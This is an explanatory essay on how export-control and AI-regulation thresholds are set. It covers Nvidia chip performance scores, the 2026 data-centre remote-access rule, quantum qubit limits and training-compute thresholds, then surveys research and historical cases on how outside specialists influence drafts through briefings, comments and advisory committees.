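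Nvidia's data sheet also gives figures twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The current rule uses the ordinary figures, so an exporter who copied the larger ones would wrongly calculate a score of 9,984.

The A100 exceeded the limit on calculation speed by 4 percent and exactly matched the limit on data transfer speed, so whoever suggested the numbers presumably consulted its data sheet. Transfer speed was sensible to measure because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two speeds. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer and much faster H100.

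| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | On the 2022 list? | On the 2023 list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

### Performance density and the H20

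In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on transfer speed, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to put a data-centre chip on the list. The change covered the A800 and H800, but a buyer could get around the new rule by replacing one large chip with several small ones. BIS therefore added the limits on performance density.

The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but the density would still be 6.04. These figures exceed the respective limits of 1,600 and 5.92, so all three chips would be on the list. Four equal chips would score 1,248 each and stay off the list, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

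The 2023 rule had a lower tier for data-centre chips, which began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just below both the 2,400 score and the 3.2 density. It scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its density was only about 2.9 because it is a large chip, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its computing power missing.

The 2023 limits were much harder to design around than the earlier ones, measured by how much arithmetic speed a chip had to give up. The A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic speed, while the H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's. But the H20 can read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3,350. When a language model answers a question, the chip has to read the model's stored numbers repeatedly, and memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. The H20 was therefore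 poorly suited to training models but good at running them. By late 2024 developers were getting better answers by letting models compute for longer before replying, which made chips like the H20 more valuable.

In April 2025, without waiting for a new formula, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, and chips with similar memory or link speeds, to China. In July it said that it would grant the licences, but Nvidia had already announced a charge of about $5.5 billion for stock and commitments it could no longer use. Chips take years to develop, and chipmakers complain that they cannot plan them if officials object to one that complies with the published limits. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had taken the opposite view in December 2023, warning that she would control any chip redesigned around a particular limit "the very next day".

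The review policy of January 2026 limits memory speed as well as the performance score. The law firm Baker McKenzie names Nvidia's H200 among the chips eligible for case-by-case review. The H200 scores 15,824, below the limit of 21,000, and reads memory at 4,800 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 6,500. Its successor, the B200, exceeds both limits. The government is now willing to consider sales of chips far above the earlier limit that Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under, since the H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20.

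### The rule of November 2026

Morrison Foerster's list of the main provisions in the rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 includes no change to the thresholds for individual chips. The rule sets a new threshold, a total score of 12,000,000, for data centres that serve companies based in China, Macau and other restricted countries. It takes at least 759 H200s to exceed that score.

The rule reverses part of BIS's earlier position. BIS told companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would expressly extend the law to remote access. BIS has now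 acted by controlling how the chips are used. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The text came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so they presumably chose the number. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the number's general purpose is to deny companies in these countries enough computing power to train or run advanced models that could support weapons development or cyberattacks. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, because they do not pose the same threat. The same chips can do either job, so this exemption depends on an operator knowing what its customers run.

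Data centres count together only if they are "linked", meaning networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Read literally, this rule lets a Chinese company rent just under the 12,000,000 threshold at each of several unconnected centres. Splitting the computing this way would make it harder to train one large model, which needs fast links, but would hardly affect running many copies of a finished one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to these customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites as subjects for comment. An engineer could contribute specific evidence of how companies divide work between sites.

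### The 34-qubit line

A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 and may make some calculations much faster. A large enough machine could break widely used encryption, but today's machines make too many errors. Governments therefore needed a measure that combined size with accuracy. The controls that several states adopted in 2024 use the number of working qubits and the average error of a basic two-qubit operation.

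| Working qubits | On the list if the two-qubit error is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01 percent |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1 percent |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2 percent |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3 percent |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4 percent |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5 percent |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6 percent |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

Germany, Spain and the Netherlands were also among these states, according to *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024) by DFN, the German research network. EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* reports that the American entry of September 2024 also begins at 34 qubits. The United States had proposed an entry in 2021, but disagreements between agencies and fear of harming American companies held it back, according to reports cited by Lawfare, a law and security website.

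It is unclear who first proposed the numbers. When New Scientist asked governments about them for *Multiple nations enact mysterious export controls on quantum computers* (2024), Britain would not give its reasons. A French spokesperson said the limits came from several years of negotiation at Wassenaar and rested on "scientific analyses of the performance of quantum computers", but declined to say who had done the analyses or whether they would be published. BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) mentions "broad technical agreement" among partners, which explains why the texts match but not the choice of 34.

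Christopher Monroe, a physicist who co-founded the quantum computing company IonQ, guessed that 34 qubits marked the point at which an ordinary computer could no longer simulate the machine. He objected to that reasoning, telling New Scientist that a machine does not become useful just because nobody can simulate it. The memory needed for a simulation also suggests that 34 qubits is too low for that point. A full simulation stores one number for each of the 2³⁴ possible states, which at 16 bytes each takes about 275 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single large server. Every extra qubit doubles the memory needed, so 50 qubits need about 18 million gigabytes, which is much closer to a real limit.

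Nguyen (2025), in a law and technology journal, finds it strange that the controls mention 2,000 qubits when the largest processor, IBM's Condor, had 1,121. This objection is weaker, because the controls also cover smaller machines if they are accurate enough, and rules that take years to negotiate should allow for future machines. The computer thresholds of the 1990s did not, and they soon became outdated. A threshold above current products also places little burden on makers at first, though controls on know-how can affect their research earlier.

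The steps in the table cause a more practical problem. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits and, by the company's figures, a two-qubit error of about 0.08 percent. Because it has fewer than 100 qubits, it would be on the list only if its error were 0.01 percent or less. Two more qubits at the same accuracy would put it on the list but add little to what it could do. The company may have had purely technical reasons for choosing 98, but future designers could choose a qubit count just low enough to stay off the list. A formula that combined qubits and error smoothly would remove the jump, but it would be harder to negotiate and explain.

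A machine's maker is often the only one who can measure its error rate, and the result depends on the method. An official who wants to check the result needs either access to the machine or an agreed test. If the drafters don't publish their reasoning, outside physicists cannot tell which methods they had in mind or suggest a better place for the steps. Governments may have good reasons for secrecy, since an explanation could reveal which codes they expect to break and when. They could still publish the measurement method without the military analysis.

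### Training compute

Regulators of AI models have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer performs to train a model. A common estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens are the units of text it is trained on. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

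The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives its developer extra duties to assess and reduce risks. Negotiators added the figure in the last talks of late 2023, and the European Commission has explained that it was meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It gave no reason for the number, which was higher than the estimate for any known model. The order used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, where a much smaller model might be dangerous.

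The AI Diffusion Rule also used the order's 10²⁶ threshold in its control on model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in its 2025 law on frontier AI.

Training compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and companies already keep records of it because computing time is expensive. Its link to danger is more doubtful. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold would soon catch the wrong models. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, responded to this kind of criticism the same year by arguing that compute should serve only as a first filter. Regulators should use it to choose which models to examine, then decide what to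 do next based on tests of the models themselves.

A compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Developers use more compute each year, so more models cross it. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, and it estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, had used more than 10²⁶. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI has estimated that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that pace, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take 10²⁵ by early 2026. Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer remarkable, but it would also exempt newer models that are as capable as ones trained with more compute. Officials never faced this trade-off with supercomputers, so they could simply raise the limit.

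Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much to total training compute, by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question or by training a small model on a larger one's answers. The EU law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk.

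The new American data-centre limit is a total score of 12,000,000, which means 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak, a customer at the limit would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Using 8-bit numbers would halve these times. The limit therefore seems low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a very large model at one rented site, but it leaves ample capacity for training smaller models and running existing ones.

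### Building in revision

A drafter can estimate how long a threshold will last:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ score of today's ordinary product)

The American computer threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years, doubling about every ten months. If ordinary computers improved at the same pace, a threshold of 28,000 would have lasted about a month after computers scoring 26,000 came on sale. A threshold set at four times the ordinary computer's score would have lasted about 19 months. A drafter can use these rough figures to decide when to schedule a review. The Wassenaar proposal form already includes a space for a review date. An expiry date is stronger because the control ends unless someone defends it, but a busy agency might lose a control it still needs.

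Reviewing a threshold is of little use if nobody has the power to change it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a legal instrument that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. California requires a state department to recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. BIS can change its own thresholds by issuing a rule, but for computers, the 1998 law required the president to send Congress a justification 60 days before each change. GAO repeatedly found these reports inadequate, and the Defense Department said part of the task was impractical. A shorter requirement that officials could meet might have given Congress more information.

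Regulators can also miss a number when they update a rule. BIS raised the main threshold for computers several times in the 1990s and after, but repeatedly overlooked a related figure of 500 MTOPS in its rules on processing times. It is safer to state a threshold once and refer to it everywhere else. When the formula changed in 2006, BIS converted some old limits by finding a chip whose old score matched the limit and calculating that chip's score under the new formula. The limit of 6 MTOPS corresponded roughly to Intel's 386 processor of the 1980s, so it became 0.00001 weighted teraflops after rounding up.

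Using several parameters can close gaps, but the effect depends on whether the rule joins them with *and* or *or*. The 2022 chip rule covered only products that exceeded one limit *and* the other, so a maker could avoid it by reducing either one. Joining the limits with *or* removes that choice but catches more harmless products, which is why the 2023 rule needed an exclusion note for gaming chips. Each added parameter also gives exporters more to measure and officials more to check. An agency can keep a reserve power to name individual products, as the government did with the H20, but companies cannot plan around that power if the agency uses it often.

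A threshold could also adjust automatically. For example, a rule might cover any computer faster than the one ranked hundredth on the Top500 list. GAO's objection to the list would then matter more, since the entries come from questionnaires that owners and manufacturers fill in, and a state could leave out a supercomputer it wanted to keep secret.

Whatever the method, the next drafter will need to know how the last one reached the number. A specialist who proposes a threshold can put the following on one page:

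- the products just above and just below it, with their scores and the data sheets behind them
- the military or other dangerous use that becomes easier above it, and the evidence for that
- the cheapest change that would bring a controlled product below it, and how much ability the product would lose
- the date when ordinary products will probably reach it, who made that forecast and what they sell
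- the other values that the drafters considered, and why they rejected them

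## How to advise from outside, before and after a draft is published

A one-page case for a threshold is useful only if it reaches the people writing the rule while they can still change it. Before a draft exists, an outside specialist can publish research, brief officials or suggest wording to them. Once an agency publishes a draft, specialists usually respond with a written comment. Economists and political scientists have studied both stages, though rarely in export control.

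### Trials of briefings

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial run with Brazil's national association of municipalities. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors going to a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter explained what the letters looked like and what studies had found about their effect on tax payments. The researchers asked local officials 15 to 24 months later whether their towns sent such letters. In the control group, 32 percent did. Attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points.

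Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised adoption by about 4 points (0.379 × 10). A specialist planning a seminar for officials should expect an effect closer to 4 points than to 10.

In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials could give up tickets in a lottery, with a trip to the United States as the prize, to learn the results of a study of early childhood programmes. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average. About a quarter did not change their estimates after seeing the results. The rest did, and they gave more weight to larger studies.

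A mayor can order reminder letters without anyone else's approval, and the letters cost little and draw hardly any objections. An export control needs the agreement of several departments, costs some companies a lot of money and may rest on classified evidence. The trial also had no group that heard the recommendation without the research, so a trusted host's advice alone might have worked just as well. The trial does show that officials sometimes lack a fact and will act on it when told.

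*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) tested the effect of briefings in the lower house of a US state legislature. A staffer for its caucus on veterans' affairs met 76 legislators one to one and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from sixteen, using a one-page handout on the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others. Zelizer gave the briefings himself, according to an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, so the result may partly reflect one keen and well-prepared briefer.

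One of the sixteen bills had a drafting error so serious that powerful lobbyists opposed it. Legislators who had a briefing on that bill were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it, even though its sponsor had apparently corrected the error by then. Zelizer singled out this bill after seeing the results, so this is weak evidence. But it suggests that a specialist who criticises a draft should go back to the same officials when the draft changes.

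Conditions in that legislature favored the briefings. None of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so few people were arguing the other side, and the briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. A briefing may also influence legislators who weren't in the meeting. Zelizer (2019) reports in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that legislators' positions are linked, so a specialist with time for one briefing should find out whom the other legislators consult.

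*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a later trial in the same legislature that tested whether the messenger matters. A caucus staffer briefed some legislators, and a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran, gave others the same information. In the raw figures, legislators supported 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer had explained to them, 13.5 percent of those the advocate had explained, and 16.3 percent of the rest. By chance, however, two popular bills had come up too often in the staffer's briefings. After adjusting for this, the staffer's estimated effect was 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and the advocate's was slightly below zero. The adjusted gap between them is small enough to be chance, so the trial is only weak evidence that legislators trust insiders more.

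In three more trials, Camp and colleagues had lobbyists for colleges email about 200 legislators in a northern state and ask them to tweet support for education funding. The emails made no difference to tweeting. Almost nobody tweeted in any group, and in the last trial nobody did, so the trials could not have detected a legislator who was persuaded but did not tweet. They also took place after the content of the proposals was largely settled. The researchers suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, during drafting.

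Whether a government adopts a change can depend more on habit than on evidence. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos reported in 2024 on 73 trials in which 30 American cities tested changes to their letters and messages. The cities kept the new version in only 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes they kept. They were much more likely to keep a change to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one. If officials who write export controls behave similarly, a specialist may do better to amend an existing list entry than to propose a new one.

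### The encryption debate of the 1990s

Encryption is the best-known case of outside researchers entering an export control debate by publishing their work. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could readily export mass-market products only if the secret key, the number that unlocks a message, was at most 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The government's own standard cipher, DES, used 56-bit keys, so it had 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many possible keys as a 40-bit cipher.

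In January 1996 seven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published a short report called *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. It turned a mathematical question into one about budgets:

| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days |
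| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

The first row is for off-the-shelf programmable chips, and the others are for custom chips. The report recommended keys of at least 75 bits for new systems, and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for twenty years, because computers would keep getting faster. An official who knew no cryptography could see that a mid-sized company could break any encryption the rules let Americans export.

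The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US government, published a report that May at Congress's request. Officials often told critics that they would think differently if they knew what the intelligence agencies knew, but 13 of the committee's 16 members had security clearances. The committee concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without classified information. It recommended loosening the controls in steps, starting by making 56-bit DES easy to export. This was well below the cryptographers' 75 bits because the committee also weighed what police and intelligence agencies would lose.

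In October 1996 the Clinton administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they first committed to "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain keys. The council's committee had recommended the 56-bit level but had advised against pushing key recovery before it had been widely tested.

Officials still maintained that DES was hard to break. In March 1998 Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, said that decrypting one message had taken 14,000 Pentium computers four months. That July the digital rights group EFF showed a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 and had found a DES key in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try all 2⁵⁶ possible keys in about nine days and would find the right one in half that time on average.

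The machine was more than thirty times slower than the 1996 estimate for a similar budget. But a factor of thirty equals only about five bits of key length, so the error hardly affected the argument. A specialist can publish a rough estimate if an error that large wouldn't change the conclusion.

Two months later the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. It also allowed longer keys for some buyers, such as insurers and medical organisations. In January 2000 it removed the key-length limit for most commercial products that had undergone a one-time technical review. This change did not cover sales to a few sanctioned countries or some sales to foreign governments.

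Most buyers in 1998 gained easier access only to the cipher that EFF had just broken, which suggests that the machine was less decisive than the timing makes it look. If officials had fully accepted the cryptographers' case, they would have allowed longer keys for everyone. They may have decided that little would be lost by easing controls on a cipher they could presumably break themselves.

Industry pressure explains the larger step better. American software companies had complained for years about lost sales, and by 1999 more than 250 members of the House, a clear majority, had cosponsored a bill to relax the controls. A presidential election was a year away. The courts added pressure too, when an appeals panel ruled in May 1999 that the restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated free speech. (The court later withdrew that ruling to hear the case again.)

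The companies' best argument was that encryption was already available from foreign suppliers. In 1999, a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers. One team member worked for an American company that sold encryption, but anyone could check the list. Foreign products had been on sale throughout the decade, though, so their existence alone cannot explain why the rules changed when they did.

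These explanations overlap, because the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had paid for the meeting at which the cryptographers prepared their report. Most likely, companies and Congress forced the decision, while the researchers made it hard for officials to defend the old limits. Without the researchers, the companies would probably still have won some concessions, but it is unclear whether they would have won as much by 2000.

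### Ready-made text

An adviser who wants more control over the result can hand officials a finished text. Staff in Congress may welcome one, because turning an idea into legal language takes time and skill. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had been pitching to lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that lawmakers wanted to see what the policy framework the company had already published would look like as a bill, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

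Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The table draws on Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

| Provision in the draft | Objection |
|---|---|
| To block a model, the Commerce Department must convince a federal court of a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | The court must consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving it available |
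| Outside evaluators register with Commerce, certify themselves and may take payment from the company they check | With no licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks |
| Commerce gets no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Only Congress could strengthen the rules later |
| Federal law overrides some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | States could no longer fill the gaps |

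The first provision depends heavily on the word "imminent". Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives working instructions for a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to have asked for them. The company's lawyers could argue that the risk is serious but not imminent, and the court would decide the point without deferring to Commerce or to the evaluator.

The objection to overriding state law is weaker on its own, since Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act would override much the same state laws. It is stronger when considered with the other provisions, because a weak federal law that replaces state laws and that no agency can update may leave the public worse protected than before. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research.

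The draft fitted poorly with Anthropic's public statements. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals. After the leak, Cimino called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in December chief executive Dario Amodei admitted that the wording on state law was too broad and that the text should not have looked like a complete bill. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amodei had not read the text and said the team had gone beyond its task.

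Mowshowitz and other critics suspected self-interest, while the company's account suggests haste. Readers can't tell which it was from the text alone. A congressional aide reading any company's draft faces the same uncertainty, and may lack the expertise to notice what a clause leaves out. Outside lawyers found most of these problems within days, but only because somebody leaked the draft.

Obernolte and Trahan had taken a safer route with their own bill by publishing an early version as a discussion draft, which LawAI, a legal research group, describes as a way to get feedback before a bill is introduced. Specialists who offer text can also publish it, mark the clauses that affect their own employers, and supply an alternative for each clause that people are likely to dispute.

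### What a useful comment contains

Once an agency has published a draft, its staff have to read every comment and decide whether to change anything. A general claim that the rule will harm innovation doesn't help them decide what to edit. The 2015 comments on intrusion software worked partly because security researchers could point to ordinary tasks that the draft's wording would cover.

A real graphics card shows what a comment needs. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 scored slightly too high for the 2023 exclusion note on gaming chips. A computer maker could have written:

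| Part of the comment | Content |
|---|---|
| The clause | The exclusion note to entry 3A090, which exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres if they score under 4,800 |
| A product wrongly caught | The GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers |
| Data | 330.3 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 5,285, about 10 percent over the limit. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, against 80 on an H100, and no fast link to other cards |
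| Replacement wording | In the note, replace "4,800" with "5,500" and add "and that have no high-speed link to other chips" |

An official could have answered this comment well by citing news reports from late 2023 that workshops in China were taking these cards apart and rebuilding them for AI servers. The commenter should raise that evidence and address it, for example by estimating how many rebuilt cards a developer would need to replace one H100. If a few would be enough, the clause may be right as it stands. Nvidia responded to the clause with a slightly slower version for China that scored below 4,800.

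Comments are normally public, so companies put sales figures and designs in a separate confidential annex. Offering a fallback also helps, because an agency that refuses to change a definition may still agree to a licence exception, a later compliance date or a written clarification.

### Do comments change rules?

Researchers usually measure the influence of comments by comparing a proposed rule with the final one. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), for more than 30 mostly low-profile rules that agencies in the Departments of Labor and Transportation issued between 1994 and 2001. Coders read almost 1,700 comments and recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation than the draft proposed. They then recorded which way the final rule had moved.

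Businesses and their associations sent about 57 percent of the comments, and public interest groups about 6 percent. The final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, and this tendency was stronger when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. The researchers found no such pattern for other groups. An earlier, smaller study of rules from three agencies, by Marissa Martino Golden in 1998, found no consistent advantage for business, so the result may depend on the agency and the kind of rule.

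Daniel Carpenter and colleagues have since studied a far larger set of comments, on the financial rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. They looked for wording that appeared in a comment and in the final rule but not in the draft. Richer organisations had more success, apparently in part because their comments were more technical. This is encouraging for specialists who can write such comments without a large budget, though the study cannot show how much the same comments would have achieved if they had come from a less familiar organisation.

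Mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send the same letter, seem to influence rules less than detailed comments do. Steven Balla and colleagues found in 2020 that the Environmental Protection Agency was less responsive to such campaigns. Many letters can show legislators that the public cares, but they give rule writers no new facts. They are also easy to fake. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fraudulent.

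Comparing a draft with the final rule doesn't fully show who influenced it or why. If a company persuades an agency before the draft comes out, the draft already contains what the company wanted, so nothing changes afterwards and the company appears to have had no influence. An agency may also propose more than it wants so that it can give something up. In 2020, Brian Libgober used a formal model to show that changes after the comment period can mislead observers about whom an agency favours, because the agency chooses its draft knowing who is likely to comment. When a rule changes in the way business asked, the cause might be better data, political pressure or a fact that officials found themselves. Distinguishing these possibilities matters for judging regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public.

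The findings also carry over imperfectly to export controls. Most American agencies have to answer significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of that court review and from the usual duty to publish a draft. Someone commenting on a BIS rule therefore has less legal leverage than someone commenting on a Labor Department rule, and depends more on officials finding the comment useful.

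### The 2018 consultation on emerging technologies

Section 1758 of the Act is an exception, because it requires notice and comment before BIS controls an emerging technology. BIS began in November 2018 with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. According to GAO, an agency issues this kind of notice when it needs more information before it can write a proposed rule, so commenters had no draft text to correct. BIS asked them how to define its fourteen categories, which technologies mattered to national security, how far each had developed and how controls would affect American leadership.

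BIS gave commenters a month, then extended the deadline by about three weeks, and received more than 200 comments. Many companies asked for narrow definitions and for controls that other countries would share, and universities asked BIS to leave basic research alone. These requests were reasonable, but asking for a narrow definition leaves the work of writing it to someone else. At this stage a specialist can help most by drafting one, with a control parameter and a list of products it would and would not cover.

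Outside experts had few other formal ways to advise BIS. BIS started recruiting for an advisory committee on emerging technologies in August 2018, but GAO reports that the committee did not meet until May 2020.

The resulting controls took years and were much narrower than the categories in the 2018 notice. The notice listed synthetic biology, for example, but the rule BIS proposed in November 2020 covered only certain software for machines that assemble and synthesise genetic material. Commenters on that proposal had a definition they could test. BIS issued the final rule in October 2021, almost three years after the first notice. The first large group of technologies that BIS controlled under the section, in October 2020, came from Wassenaar decisions of the year before.

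The resulting controls were narrow and multilateral, as many commenters had asked, but that is poor evidence that the comments caused this outcome. The statute required BIS to consider the effect on American research and to seek agreement with other countries, and Wassenaar's members had been negotiating their changes anyway. A definition that appeared first in a comment and later in a rule would be stronger evidence of influence.

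In a 2009 study of advance notices at the Transportation Department, Keith Naughton and colleagues found some evidence that people who commented at this stage could influence what the agency later proposed. Officials have not yet defended a draft at that point, so they lose less by changing their minds.

### Commenting on a rule already in force

In January 2020 BIS placed export controls on one kind of AI software through an interim final rule. The 2018 notice had listed neural networks and computer vision in general. The new entry covered only software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse satellite and aerial images, and only if it had four features. One was a graphical interface for marking objects in the images, such as vehicles or houses. The people best able to judge whether these were the right four features could comment on them only after the rule was issued.

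By the time officials read comments on an interim final rule, some firms will have benefited from it and will defend it. Changing the rule also means admitting a mistake in public, whereas officials can edit a proposal quietly. Requests for a correction, a clarification or a new exception are therefore more likely to succeed than requests to start again. In 2022, BIS made this kind of limited change to its licence exception for cybersecurity exports.

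One advantage of late comments is that companies can report what has happened instead of predicting it. A data-centre operator can count the customers it had to turn away, the hours its lawyers spent on one definition and the licence applications still pending.

The timetable can limit even that. Comments on the remote-access rule of November 2026 close on 19 January 2027. Data centres have 90 days to obtain licences for existing customers. If that period runs from the effective date, it ends on 17 February, about four weeks too late for anyone to describe the result in a comment. An operator can still write to BIS after the deadline, or use its comment to ask for a second round of comments after the first licensing decisions.

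## How to serve on an advisory committee or drafting panel

Members of an official committee may see a draft months before it is published for comment, and on some panels they write it themselves. Officials can ignore the advice of BIS's technical advisory committees, but the experts who chaired the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wrote the text that companies later signed.

### The work of a BIS committee

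In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had six technical advisory committees. Four followed parts of the control list, such as sensors and lasers, one looked for emerging technologies, and one dealt with regulations and procedures. According to the bureau's *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Members* (2024), members met about four times a year for one or two days, joined calls between meetings and often drafted recommendations. They had to be American citizens and could not represent a company controlled by a foreign government. BIS did not pay them or cover their travel. It says it tries to balance large and small companies, which is harder because large companies can more easily afford these terms.

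Committees can discuss very specific subjects. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Members* (2023) lists an industry presentation on the energy density threshold for next-generation rechargeable batteries on the agenda for an open session in May 2023. A battery engineer on the committee could have told officials how soon ordinary products would reach that threshold. The clearest case of a committee's advice becoming a rule is still the 2006 computer formula, which BIS credits to its Information Systems committee.

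### The charter of August 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a new two-year charter for its Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee on 6 August 2026. The committee advises on technologies that may emerge over the next five or ten years and could need controls. Under the *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter*, the secretary of commerce appoints up to 50 members and can dismiss them at will. The members elect their own chair, though the secretary may recommend candidates. A BIS employee approves every agenda, attends every meeting and can end a meeting early if that is in the public interest.

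BIS expects the committee to cost $27,498 a year, or about $550 for each of 50 members. That includes 0.3 of a staff post, roughly 16 weeks of one employee's time, which is enough to arrange meetings and circulate papers but not to do much research. Members have to bring their own data, which for many means their employer's data.

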